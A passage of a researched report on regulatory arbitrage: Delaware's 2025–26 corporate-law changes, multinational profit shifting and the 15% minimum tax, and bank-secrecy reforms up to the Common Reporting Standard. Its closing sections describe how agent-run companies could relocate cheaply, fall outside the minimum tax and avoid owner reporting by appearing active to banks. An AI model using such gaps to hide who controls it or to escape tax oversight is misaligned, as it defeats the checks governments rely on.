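Shareholders challenged the law, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on 27 February 2026. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026), the decision covered the provisions that apply the law retroactively.

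#### What Delaware had to lose

The panel that forecasts Delaware's revenue, DEFAC (2026), estimated in June 2026 that annual taxes on corporations, LLCs and partnerships would raise $1.89 billion that fiscal year. This is 27% of the state's general revenue, or about 30% with filing fees. Bouthier (2026), in *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy*, puts the share at more than a third of the operating budget. Including unclaimed property, such as uncashed cheques, could produce a share that high. Delaware can often claim this property because the company holding it is incorporated there.

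Texas has no comparable stake, which may make it a less reliable home for companies. Roberta Romano argued in 1985 that Delaware's dependence on this money "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers". Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) applies her argument to the November 2026 elections, when Texas voters replaced all three judges on the court that hears appeals from the new business court. They also elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the business court's judges in 2028. Companies that moved to Texas for management-friendly courts may therefore soon lose them.

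#### Was this loosening under threat of exit?

Senate Bill 21 is probably the clearest American case of a state changing its law to keep companies since New York did so to stop them from leaving for New Jersey. Cooley describes the bill as a response to talk of an exodus. Delaware's Secretary of State later told the forecasting panel that it had helped ease companies' anxiety (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). The bill moved the law in the direction the departing companies wanted, but the fall in share prices that Khoo and Tallarita measured suggests that many investors hadn't asked for it.

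The threat of companies leaving may not be the only reason Delaware amended its law. Many lawyers thought the courts had gone too far, so legislators may have believed they were correcting a mistake. *Should Corporate Law Go Private? (2025)* attributes the shape of the amendments to interest-group politics and rejects a simple story of states competing for customers. But both explanations are compatible with a threat of exit. A founder who controls a large company is both a customer and a lobbyist, and the possibility of leaving makes the lobbying more effective. The merits of the old rule also don't explain why Delaware acted when it did.

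The threat of companies leaving Delaware was much larger than the actual movement. Franchise tax receipts from corporations were $1,324 million in fiscal 2025 and an estimated $1,338 million in 2026, so the departures had no visible effect on them. Tax models predict this pattern, in which governments make concessions before many companies have left. Companies continued to leave after the concession. Analysis Group put Delaware's net loss at 11 large companies by mid-2025, and the number more than doubled over the following year. More might have left without the bill, but there is no way to observe that.

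The federal constraint Roe describes seems to have been weak at the time. Newsday describes federal enforcement of securities law as being at an extreme low, and Delaware had little reason to fear that Congress would punish it for favoring controlling shareholders too much.

Delaware made concessions to a few large companies that could credibly leave, but it raised taxes on many small ones that probably wouldn't bother. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* show 334,461 new entities in 2025, 15% more than the year before, and 70% of them were LLCs. In 2026 legislators raised the annual tax on an LLC from $300 to $400, the first increase since 2014 according to the Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware think tank. DEFAC expects this tax on LLCs and partnerships to raise 24% more in fiscal 2027, which implies that it expects most of them to stay.

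### What would keep an AI-run company in place

An AI-run company would most likely start among the small customers, since Bayern's method uses an LLC. An agent could make the company far less passive than other small customers. In Eldar and Magnolfi's model, companies stay put partly because reconsidering is expensive, but an agent could compare all 51 jurisdictions every month using only some computing time. If π rose from 2% to 100% in the earlier example, the chance of moving to Nevada in a given year would rise from 0.8% to 40%. The 40% is an upper limit, because an owner may not want the agent to spend its time on this, and moving still involves fees and paperwork.

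Local ties would also weaken. A company with no employees has no standing as a large local employer, and one that drafts its own filings has no local law firm urging it to stay. However, an agent might still choose Delaware without comparing the alternatives, because language models learn from a great deal of legal advice that recommends it. No study cited here has tested this.

Delaware's courts matter most when owners disagree, investors sue or someone buys the company. A phone-charger shop with one owner will rarely face any of these, so it loses little by leaving Delaware. The courts would matter more to an AI-run company with several investors.

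Of the things that keep a company registered where it is, AI does least to weaken the influence of investors. Walter (2026), in *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*, advises start-ups to remain in Delaware because venture investors still prefer it, and an agent can't change that preference by filing papers faster. Shareholders can also vote down a move, though a company with a single owner holds no such vote. In June 2026, only 31% of the votes supported a proposal by the aircraft maker Archer Aviation to leave for Texas.

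## Corporate tax data and the 15% minimum tax

American companies rarely change their state of incorporation, but multinationals move profits to low-tax countries every year, usually without moving anything else. Tax data are therefore better than incorporation data for studying what happens to a rule when the thing it covers can easily move elsewhere. They also cover an attempted remedy, the 15% minimum tax on large multinationals that more than 130 countries and territories agreed to in 2021. The first studies of its effects came out in 2026.

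### How a patent moves profit

A company that designs and sells phone chargers in a country with a 30% tax on profits can transfer its patent to a subsidiary in a tax haven that charges 5%, then pay the subsidiary 100 a year to use it. The company's taxable profit at home falls by 100, which saves 30 in tax, while the subsidiary pays 5 to the haven. The group saves 25 a year, although its engineers, factory and customers have not moved.

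A group can also shift profit by borrowing from its own subsidiary in a haven and deducting the interest, or by selling goods to that subsidiary too cheaply. Tax authorities try to prevent this with the arm's-length principle, under which members of a group must charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. The principle works tolerably well for steel or wheat. But if a company has never licensed its patent to anyone else, there may be no comparable price, and the company knows far more than the tax inspector about what the patent is worth.

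*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2018) notes that Google reported $19.2 billion of revenue in Bermuda in 2016, though it had almost no staff there. An AI developer could shift revenue in the same way, since an algorithm is as easy to assign to a subsidiary as a patent.

### How much profit moves

Companies don't report how much profit they have shifted, so economists have to infer it. The published version of the same paper, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), does this by comparing profits with wages. Local firms in havens typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit for every dollar they pay in wages. Foreign firms in Ireland made $8. The method assumes that, without profit shifting, foreign firms in a haven would be only as profitable as local ones:

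shifted profit = foreign firms' profit − (local firms' profit per dollar of wages × foreign firms' wages).

If foreign firms in a haven pay $10 billion in wages and report $80 billion in profit, while local firms make 50 cents of profit per dollar of wages, the estimated shifted profit is 80 − (0.5 × 10), or $75 billion. The estimates for 41 havens add up to $616 billion for 2015, or 36% of the profits multinationals made outside their home countries.

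The estimate is too high if foreign firms in havens are more profitable for genuine reasons, such as better machinery or research. Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in capital could explain at most 10% of the gap. Research is an unlikely explanation, because only 8% of the research staff at American multinationals' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens in 2014. The gap is fairly new. In the 1960s and 1970s, American subsidiaries in havens were about as profitable as those elsewhere, but by 2015 they made $3.46 in profit per dollar of wages, compared with 46 cents elsewhere.

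#### Disputes over the estimate

Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, argue that researchers have exaggerated profit shifting by misreading American data on companies that own other companies. If a Dutch holding company owns a German factory that earns 10, the 10 can appear in the income of both, and a careless researcher would attribute 10 of profit to the Netherlands that was earned in Germany. Tørsløv and colleagues reply that their main sources, national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned firms, do not include profits twice. They also reached a similar total from separate data on unusually large payments of royalties, interest and fees into havens. This is a good defence of the 2015 figure, but estimates for earlier decades are less secure because they assume that shifting worldwide grew at the same rate as shifting by American companies.

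Another objection is to the list of havens, which includes Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Belgium. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours lower taxes, argues that the 2018 version confuses ordinary competition between developed countries with evasion. The distinction matters less for measuring regulatory arbitrage, which is often legal, than for deciding whom to blame.

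The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, notes that the sums are small next to public budgets. Foreign multinationals pay corporate tax worth about 0.4% of world GDP, or slightly more than 1% of all tax revenue. Still, other data also imply large losses. *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies* (Fuest, Greil and colleagues, 2025) uses the country-by-country reports that more than 3,600 companies file with tax authorities, which cover their operations in havens. Extrapolated to all large multinationals, its results imply that governments lose more than $150 billion a year.

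#### The decline since 2018

In the newest figures, from *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate that companies shifted $1,038 billion in profits in 2023. This is far more than in 2015, but foreign profits grew faster, so the share of them that companies shifted fell from 36% to 34%. That share had been rising by 0.7 percentage points a year before 2015, and at that rate it would have passed 40% by 2023. Governments' losses fell from 8.4% of corporate tax receipts in 2015 to 7.6% in 2023.

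American companies account for the entire decline since 2018. They shifted more than half of their foreign profits in that year and 41% in 2023, while the share for companies from other countries rose from 27% to 31%. The decline followed a 2017 law that cut the American corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and put a minimum tax on some of the income that American companies earn abroad. Gidron and colleagues don't claim to have separated the effects of the two changes. If the minimum tax caused most of the decline, a large country can curb arbitrage by its own companies without an international agreement. If the rate cut caused most of it, American companies shifted less partly because the government had cut its own rate to compete with other countries.

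### Falling tax rates

Between 1985 and 2018, the average statutory corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49% to 24%. In 1992 a European committee proposed a minimum of 30%, which was then lower than any rate in Europe apart from a special Irish rate for manufacturers. Within ten years, a third of the European Union's members had rates at or below that minimum.

Falling rates alone don't prove that governments were reacting to each other, because the same economists might have persuaded them all to cut. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) tested for such reactions in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* by estimating how a country's rate responds to the rates of others. A response of 0.5, for example, would mean that a country cuts its rate by 5 points when the others cut theirs by 10.

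They used data from 21 countries between 1982 and 1999, when many governments lifted capital controls, which restrict moving money abroad. They found that governments responded to each other's tax rates only if they had no such controls. This points to competition for mobile money, because a new fashion in economics should have influenced countries with controls too. In their model, the removal of controls explains almost all of the fall in rates. An earlier version of the paper, Devereux and colleagues (2002), also found that countries with high taxes responded more strongly than those with low taxes.

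This is some of the best evidence that governments loosen a rule because those it covers can leave, which is the second test of a race to the bottom, but it isn't conclusive. *What do we know about corporate tax competition?* (Devereux and Loretz, 2012), a survey of the research, says that attempts to prove tax competition exists are inconclusive at best and that most of the evidence comes from the European Union. It also reports that small countries appear to lead the cuts, as the models of small havens predict.

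#### Why rates didn't reach zero

In the simplest models, where capital is perfectly mobile and there are many countries, competition drives the tax on capital to zero. Devereux and Loretz say that the data clearly do not support this. They discuss several possible reasons:

- A company may accept a tax to be near a large market or a cluster of suppliers and skilled workers.
- Without a corporate tax, people could avoid income tax by setting up a company and leaving their earnings in it.
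- Voters may want companies to pay what they see as a fair share, whatever economists think of the tax.

The first reason would apply less to an AI-run company than to a car maker, because software does not need a pool of skilled workers nearby. The other two depend on what governments need and voters want, so they would remain even if companies became more mobile.

#### Why revenue held up

Corporate tax revenue has stayed roughly stable as a share of the economy even though tax rates have halved. A common explanation is that governments also removed deductions, so companies paid the lower rate on more of their profit. Gidron and colleagues think this effect is too small to explain the stable revenue. The average rate companies actually paid still fell from 27% in 1967 to 20% in 2023. Some reforms instead widened deductions or exemptions, and *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025)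 found that each additional reform of this kind was associated with a fall of 0.38 percentage points in the rate that multinationals' subsidiaries paid.

The better explanation is that there was more profit to tax. Corporate profits rose from 14% of world income in 1975 to 20% in 2023. A 27% tax on 14% of income raises 3.8% of income, and a 20% tax on 20% of income raises 4%. If companies had still paid 27% and profits had grown just as much, governments would have collected about a third more. Revenue can therefore stay stable during a serious race to the bottom, but the comparison doesn't show that 27% was the right rate or that governments would have spent the extra money well.

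### How the minimum tax works

The minimum tax is known as Pillar Two because it was the second half of a plan negotiated through the OECD. It applies to corporate groups with annual revenue above €750 million and works country by country, so a group can't use high taxes in France to make up for low ones in Bermuda. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in some country, one of three rules raises the total to 15%:

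1. The country where the group reports the profit can collect the difference itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can collect it.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under a backstop, and they divide it according to how many staff and physical assets the group has in each.

If a subsidiary earns a profit of 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5%, the top-up tax is (15% − 5%) × 100, or 10, whichever country collects it.

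| Who applies the minimum tax | Haven collects | Parent's country collects | Other countries collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The haven | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| The parent's country, but not the haven | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Only other countries | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

The minimum reduces the reward for shifting profits but doesn't remove it. In the patent example, the group saved 25 by paying tax at 5% instead of 30%. With a 15% minimum, it still saves 15. World Commerce Review's *How the GMT changes the taxation of MNEs* forecasts that the global average gap in effective tax rates between investment hubs and other countries will fall from 14.2 percentage points to 7.5.

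#### Why havens adopted it

Hebous and Keen's model requires a safeguard against undercutting, and the top-up provides it. Once enough other countries apply the top-up, a haven that stays out attracts no companies with its 5% rate and lets another government collect the other 10 percentage points. If the haven charges the top-up itself, it collects three times as much revenue, and the group pays no more tax in total.

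Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals. Ireland adopted a domestic top-up tax but kept its 12.5% rate for smaller companies. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) predicts this kind of split. Havens have no reason to offer large groups less than 15%, but they can still compete for smaller companies.

Ireland's tax revenue has risen so far. Multinationals paid an additional €1 billion in July 2026 as the new 15% rate took effect, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July as new 15% tax rate kicks in* (2026). In December the finance minister, Simon Harris, forecast that the top-up tax would raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

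#### Who has adopted it

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Indonesia were among the first to apply the tax, in 2024. By July 2026 more than 60 countries and territories had done so, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. That is fewer than half of the 147 members of the OECD's negotiating group, but non-participants matter less than in most agreements because participating countries can tax profits that a multinational reports in a country that stayed out. The OECD also keeps a central record of national laws that meet the common standard, so governments can see when another country's top-up tax takes priority over their own.

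### The American exemption

The United States helped to revive the plan in 2021, when the Biden administration endorsed a 21% minimum, but Congress never passed even the 15% version. According to the Fair Tax Foundation's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking*, the main objection was to the backstop, which would let foreign governments tax American companies on profits made elsewhere. The United States already had its own minimum tax on foreign income, but at a lower rate. The American tax also applies to a company's foreign income as a whole, so high taxes in one country can make up for almost none in another.

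In 2025 Congress considered section 899, which critics called a "revenge tax" on countries whose taxes Congress considered unfair to Americans. Congress dropped it, and in June the G7 countries announced a deal to exempt American groups from parts of the minimum tax. The whole negotiating group agreed to this "side-by-side" arrangement on 5 January 2026. The official justification, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

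The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later. It covers the parent country's top-up and the backstop, but not domestic top-ups. Other countries may apply for the same treatment, but only the United States qualified initially. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) says the negotiating group will reassess the arrangement by 2029.

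An American group with the profit of 100 in the earlier example still owes 10 to a haven that has a domestic top-up tax. If the haven has none, no other foreign government can now collect the 10 under the minimum-tax rules, and the group faces only the American tax. This matters because American parent companies ultimately receive about half of the profits that multinationals shift to havens.

The exemption gives havens less reason to take part. A haven can't cancel the top-up for American groups alone, because a discriminatory tax doesn't count under the common standard. But City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* warns that a haven whose investment is mostly American could abolish its top-up entirely. It would give up 10 from each American subsidiary in the hope of attracting more of them. Non-American groups there would still pay 15%, but the extra 10 would go to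 other governments.

The negotiations also show the limits of the backstop, which was meant to make refusing the minimum tax pointless. It worked on small havens that could not retaliate, but the United States, which could threaten taxes of its own, got an exemption that no haven could have won.

### Carve-outs, credits and subsidies

The minimum tax has always left countries some room to compete for real activity. When the transitional rates end, a group will be able to exclude profit equal to 5% of its payroll and physical assets in a country before calculating the top-up. If the haven subsidiary is an office with a payroll of 2 and equipment worth 2, it can exclude only 0.2 of its 100 profit, and the top-up is still almost 10. If it is a factory with a payroll of 200 and assets of 400, it can exclude 30. The top-up then falls to 10% of 70, or 7, and the group pays 12 in total.

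This exclusion favours AI companies that build their own data centres. A €10 billion data centre in a low-tax country would initially shelter €500 million of profit a year from the top-up tax. That amount would fall as the equipment lost value.

Governments can also charge 15% and give some of it back. The company keeps more if the money comes as a cash grant, because the rules treat a grant as income rather than as a tax cut. Suppose a country charges 15 on a profit of 100 and pays the company a grant of 10 for research. The company's income is now 110 and its minimum tax is 16.5, so it owes another 1.5 and keeps 93.5. If the country instead cut the tax bill by 10, the company would owe the full 10 as a top-up and keep 85. Governments can therefore still compete through subsidies, but the rules won't recognize a country's tax if the government refunds the top-up to whoever paid it.

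*The New Pillar Two Framework* (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026) describes four new safe harbours in the January 2026 package, one of which protects tax incentives that depend on real activity. City AM judges that this dilutes the 15% rate at the margins but leaves the system far from where it was before. Governments seem willing to use such incentives. *OECD finds tax reforms favor investment while budget pressures grow* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises an OECD review of 92 jurisdictions, which found that many offered targeted tax breaks for investment in 2025 despite pressure on their budgets.

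Competing through subsidies may do less harm than competing for profits that are only booked in a country on paper, since the winner at least gets a factory or laboratory. But it can cost governments as much, and it favours countries that can afford the subsidies.

### First results

*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, a 2026 OECD working paper by Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, is the first large study of how companies responded to the tax. Like the Nevada studies, it uses a difference-in-differences design. It compares groups with revenue just above €750 million to otherwise similar groups just below it, before and after the tax began in 2024.

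The effective tax rate of groups above the threshold rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to those below it. Extrapolating from this, the paper estimates that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4–3.4% of global corporate tax receipts. The paper finds no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

The revenue figure is less certain than the rise in tax rates because it assumes that the largest multinationals will respond like groups near the threshold, although they use havens in different ways. One year may also be too short to show the effect on investment, because companies plan factories years ahead. Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, projects from research on other taxes that a 1.7-point rise would eventually reduce investment by about 8%, but the carve-out for physical assets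 should soften the effect.

Michel's argument about revenue is stronger. In 2023 the OECD predicted that the minimum tax would raise corporate tax receipts by 9%, roughly three times its estimate of the gain for 2024. Part of the shortfall reflects slow adoption, since some important havens introduced their top-up taxes only in 2025. The American exemption will reduce later revenue but could not have affected 2024.

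Michel also notes that tax rates rose most for groups whose home country had adopted the top-up tax on parent companies, and concludes that countries could have achieved a similar result by acting alone. The decline in profit shifting by American companies after 2017 partly supports this. But a country that acts alone gives its companies a reason to move their headquarters or sell themselves to a foreign buyer. An international agreement removes much of that incentive, because a company would face the same minimum tax in its new home country.

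It is too early to know whether the tax has reduced profit shifting. Gidron and colleagues' figures stop in 2023, the year before the tax began. Using Slovak tax records, *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (2025) projects that top-ups will provide 45% of Slovakia's increase in revenue, or €53 million. The other 55% would come from ordinary Slovak corporate tax, as companies have less reason to shift profits abroad.

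### Why most AI-run companies would fall outside it

The phone-charger shop run by an agent would have to grow enormously to reach the €750 million revenue threshold. The threshold applies to a whole corporate group, so a large business can't avoid it by splitting into subsidiaries. LoPucki's self-copying companies might avoid it if no common parent controlled them, since each would then be a separate small company.

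Even without the threshold, the rules would be hard to apply to a company with no human owner. A memberless company in a haven has no parent company whose home country could collect the top-up tax. The backstop works only if the group has staff or assets in a country that applies it, and a company that rents its servers and hires nobody may have neither. Its only connection to such a country might be its customers, and having customers in a country does not make a company subject to the minimum tax there.

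## Before-and-after studies of bank-information exchange

The minimum tax on companies is too new to show how an international agreement affects arbitrage over many years, but efforts against bank secrecy have a longer record. Since 2005, governments have tried three ways of taxing money that their residents hide in foreign banks, and researchers have tracked the deposits each time. The first two mostly led depositors to move their money around, while the third seems to have cut evasion by more than half.

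A person who lives in France owes French tax on interest from a Swiss bank account. The tax depends on where the owner lives, so moving money to Switzerland doesn't change what the owner owes. It did make the debt hard to discover when Swiss banks, unlike French ones, didn't report interest to the French tax authority. Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023) estimate in the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that owners failed to declare around 90% of offshore wealth before the 2010s.

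### The EU Savings Directive

From July 2005, EU members and 15 offshore centres, including Switzerland, applied one of two systems to interest earned by EU households abroad. Banks either reported the interest to the household's home country or deducted a tax and kept the household's name secret. Most offshore centres chose the tax and passed three-quarters of the revenue to the home country. The rate started at 15% and rose to 35% by 2011. Households could avoid the tax by letting the bank report their interest, so only those hiding their income paid it.

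The directive was also easy to avoid. An owner could move the account to a place outside the scheme, such as Panama or Singapore. The owner could also put it in a company's name, because the directive covered only accounts that households held directly.

Johannesen (2014), in *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, studied the effect with a difference-in-differences design, like the Nevada and minimum-tax studies, using cross-border deposit statistics from the Bank for International Settlements. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the directive did nothing, because total foreign deposits in Switzerland grew faster after 2005 than before. The directive didn't apply to people outside the EU, so their Swiss deposits indicate what would have happened without it. Suppose each group starts with 100, and non-EU deposits then grow to 120 while EU deposits fall to 78. The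 estimated effect is 78 ÷ 120 − 1, or −35%. The estimate assumes that the two groups' deposits would otherwise have followed the same path, as they had for years before 2005.

The actual fall was 30–40%, within the two quarters around the start date. The tax applied only to interest, so an account of €100,000 paying 3% would have owed €450 in the first year. Many owners evidently found it cheaper or safer to avoid the tax than to pay it.

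Owners seem to have brought little of the money back to their home countries. Deposits from countries with low taxes on interest did not fall the most, as they should have if owners were bringing money home, since doing so costs less in those countries. Owners voluntarily disclosed only about 6% of the interest that EU residents earned in Switzerland in 2005 and 11% in 2007. Swiss deposits in the name of Panamanian companies rose by between 64% and 129%, depending on the method, which suggests that some owners left their money in Switzerland and changed only the name on the account.

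EU residents' deposits in Panama and Macao roughly quadrupled in the version of the analysis that Johannesen considers more reliable. These deposits had been tiny, so the increase can account for only part of the money that left Switzerland. Johannesen had no comparable figures for other havens outside the scheme. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Economist spots tax haven loophole in EU legislation*, the EU revised the directive in 2014 to close the shell-company loophole that this research had identified.

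### Information on request after 2009

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened sanctions against tax havens that refused to share bank information. The OECD listed 42 havens as non-compliant and said that each had to sign at least 12 information-exchange treaties to comply. Within five days, all of them had promised to do so. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, found that almost a third of the treaties that havens signed that year were with other havens, which did not help the countries losing tax.

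The treaties were also hard to use. A tax authority had to name a taxpayer and give good grounds for suspicion, and it could not ask for a list of its residents with accounts. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Owners could also move their money to a haven that had no treaty with their home country. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in August 2009, someone taped one of France's richest people and a wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had committed to exchanging information with France.

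Johannesen and Zucman tested whether others did the same, using deposits in 13 havens from 2003 to 2011. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman think likely, evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

Each treaty France signed with a haven also raised French deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with France, but not in havens that had one. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed two compliant treaties, rose 60%, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell 15%.

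Deposits between banks, which personal tax evasion doesn't affect, did not respond to the treaties. This makes it less likely that the havens signing treaties were simply in decline. The evidence of movement between havens is less robust than the evidence of the fall itself, because it disappeared in estimates that allowed for everything that changed in each haven from year to year.

Some owners might have left their money in place and started to declare it. In Switzerland, the study found that the declared share of interest rose no faster for countries with a treaty than for those without one. It could not rule out better compliance elsewhere.

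### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

The United States had less need to negotiate. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which took effect in 2014 and required banks worldwide to report accounts held by Americans. The law helped only the American tax authority, but other governments soon wanted the same information about their own residents.

The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014 at the G20's request. Banks identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling investments. Each year, the bank's government sends these reports to the customer's home country, even if that country has no reason to suspect the customer. If a company mainly holds investments, the bank must also report the people who control it.

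The first exchanges took place in 2017. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025, including those of the main offshore centres. A country normally has to supply information to receive it, which excludes some poorer countries that can't collect the data. The United States, the world's largest financial centre, has not joined and relies on FATCA.

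#### Why havens gave up secrecy

Under FATCA, a foreign bank that refuses to cooperate faces a 30% withholding tax on certain payments from the United States. A bank that received $100 million a year in American interest and dividends could therefore lose $30 million, which might be far more than it earned from hiding a few clients. The threat works like a market-access rule, because a bank can't escape it by moving to another tax haven unless it also gives up its American investments.

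The 2009 blacklist was a cruder threat, and havens could avoid it by signing treaties that cost them little. But the Common Reporting Standard removed one of their main reasons to resist. A haven that shared bank information alone would lose customers to its rivals, as Guernsey's experience suggests, but it would lose fewer if nearly all of them did the same. Elsayyad and Konrad model a similar situation, in which a large country can close havens more cheaply by dealing with all of them at once. Johannesen and Zucman say their results support that model's case for a single multilateral agreement.

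A haven that joins an information exchange may not enforce its rules. Its regulator gains no tax revenue by catching a foreign tax evader, and its banks may lose a client. Parrinello summarises research by Annette Alstadsæter, Elisa Casi and two colleagues, in which strong enforcement by havens increased the return of money to owners' home countries by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect.

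### How far evasion fell

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the Common Reporting Standard reduced deposits in havens by 11.5%. For 2014 to 2017, they compared havens with other countries, whose deposits should not have fallen. In a 2018 draft of the paper, they also estimated that cross-border deposits in the United States rose by about 9% relative to those elsewhere. They called this result preliminary, and the draft covered only five havens, not including Switzerland or Singapore.

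The 11.5% fall is almost the same as the effect of a treaty for information exchange on request, but deposit data may understate what automatic exchange achieved, because some owners may have kept their deposits in Jersey and begun to declare them. To check this, researchers need to match bank reports to tax records, as the EU Tax Observatory's researchers were able to do in Denmark.

They looked at Danish households that transferred money to or from their own foreign accounts in two consecutive years. These households must have had an account at the end of the first year, yet in about 30% of cases the foreign country had sent no report. Alstadsæter and colleagues then assumed that the standard misses 30% of offshore wealth worldwide and captures the other 70%:

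untaxed share = 0.7 × evasion rate on reported wealth + 0.3 × evasion rate on unreported wealth.

| Scenario | Evasion on reported wealth | Evasion on unreported wealth | Share of offshore wealth untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 50% | 15% |
| Central | 0% | 90% | 27% |
| High | 10% | 100% | 37% |

In the central scenario, the untaxed share fell by a factor of about three, from around 90% to 27%. Even in the high scenario, it fell by more than half. The total amount offshore didn't fall relative to the world economy, so owners mostly kept their money abroad but lost the ability to hide it.

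These worldwide estimates are based largely on one country with a capable tax authority, and the evasion rates are assumptions. Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well, and describes preliminary work in which havens reported about 40% less wealth than the estimated total. Using 40% instead of 30% in the central scenario would raise the untaxed share from 27% to 36%.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less precise. Sarfo (2023) notes that the International Monetary Fund had reached a similar conclusion a few years earlier and described its evidence on offshore deposits as strong. The OECD's *Global Forum Secretariat's capacity building and outreach work further expands* (2025) reports that governments identified almost €4 billion in additional revenue in 2023 by exchanging information, both automatically and on request. That is small next to trillions in offshore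 wealth, but it may leave out revenue from people who began to declare their income without an investigation.

### Which features made the difference

| | Savings Directive | Treaties on request | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the home country receives | From most havens, revenue without names | Answers about people it already suspects | Yearly reports on accounts |
| Accounts held by shell companies | Exempt until the 2014 revision | Covered | Covered if the company mainly holds investments |
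| Places covered | EU members and 15 offshore centres | Havens that have a treaty with the owner's country | Nearly every haven, but not the United States |
| What happened | Owners moved accounts or changed the name on them | Owners moved accounts to havens without a treaty | Most money stayed, and owners declared much more of it |

The Savings Directive and the treaties both failed, and both left out many havens. Banks applied the directive's tax automatically, but owners still escaped it, so automatic operation was not enough. The treaties already allowed tax authorities to reach the people behind shell companies, and that was not enough either.

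Johannesen and Zucman provide the best evidence that this mattered. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose only in havens that had no treaty with that country and did not participate in the Savings Directive.

Wide coverage alone probably wouldn't have been enough either. Even if every haven had signed treaties to share information on request, a tax authority would still have needed to suspect someone before it could ask. The Common Reporting Standard combined near-universal coverage with automatic reports that name the owner. Governments introduced these features together, so we can't tell from the studies how much each contributed. The safest conclusion is that the combination worked where havens enforced it.

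The pressure on havens mattered too, but it doesn't explain the difference in results. Threats led to hundreds of treaties in 2009, but many were useless because of the partners havens chose. The effect of a threat therefore depends on what it requires havens to do.

### What still escapes

Bank-deposit statistics miss shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland when Johannesen and Zucman wrote. They also assign an account to the country of its legal owner, so an account that a German holds through a Panamanian company counts as Panamanian. When money leaves a haven, the statistics don't show whether the owner took it home or bought something that banks don't report.

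Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British real estate. Other account holders bought citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000, so that a bank would send its report to the new country instead of the one where they lived. Haven deposits from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% after the sales began.

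Money can also go to the United States. When Argentina offered an amnesty in 2016, its residents disclosed foreign bank deposits, 45% of which were in the United States. FATCA has weaker rules than the Common Reporting Standard on identifying the people behind an account, and other governments have no equivalent of FATCA's 30% tax to use against American banks. The United States is the country best able to put pressure on others, and it has kept an exemption for itself here, as it has with the minimum tax.

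#### Crypto-assets and property in 2026

Governments are now extending automatic exchange to some of these assets. Under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, exchanges and wallet providers must report their users' identities, balances and transactions. In November 2024 the OECD's forum on tax transparency agreed to seek worldwide adoption, according to its *Global Forum Annual Report 2024*. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to the framework, but only 26 to a similar agreement on property. Parrinello expects both to be operating by 2028 if countries pass the necessary laws.

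The property agreement is weaker because it covers only information that governments already have "readily available". Both also start with fewer members than the 125 that exchange bank data, so they could have the same flaw as the 2009 treaties if the missing countries include attractive places to hold these assets.

#### Accounts of AI-run companies

Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks report a company's owners only if the company is passive, which means that at least half of its income comes from sources like interest, dividends and rent, or at least half of its assets produce such income. The phone-charger shop run by an agent would count as active, so its bank would not have to report the owner. Active companies already held about a quarter of the reported wealth in a study of 16 countries that Parrinello describes. A bank also relies at first on the customer's own description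 of the business, and an agent could do enough real trade to make that description true.

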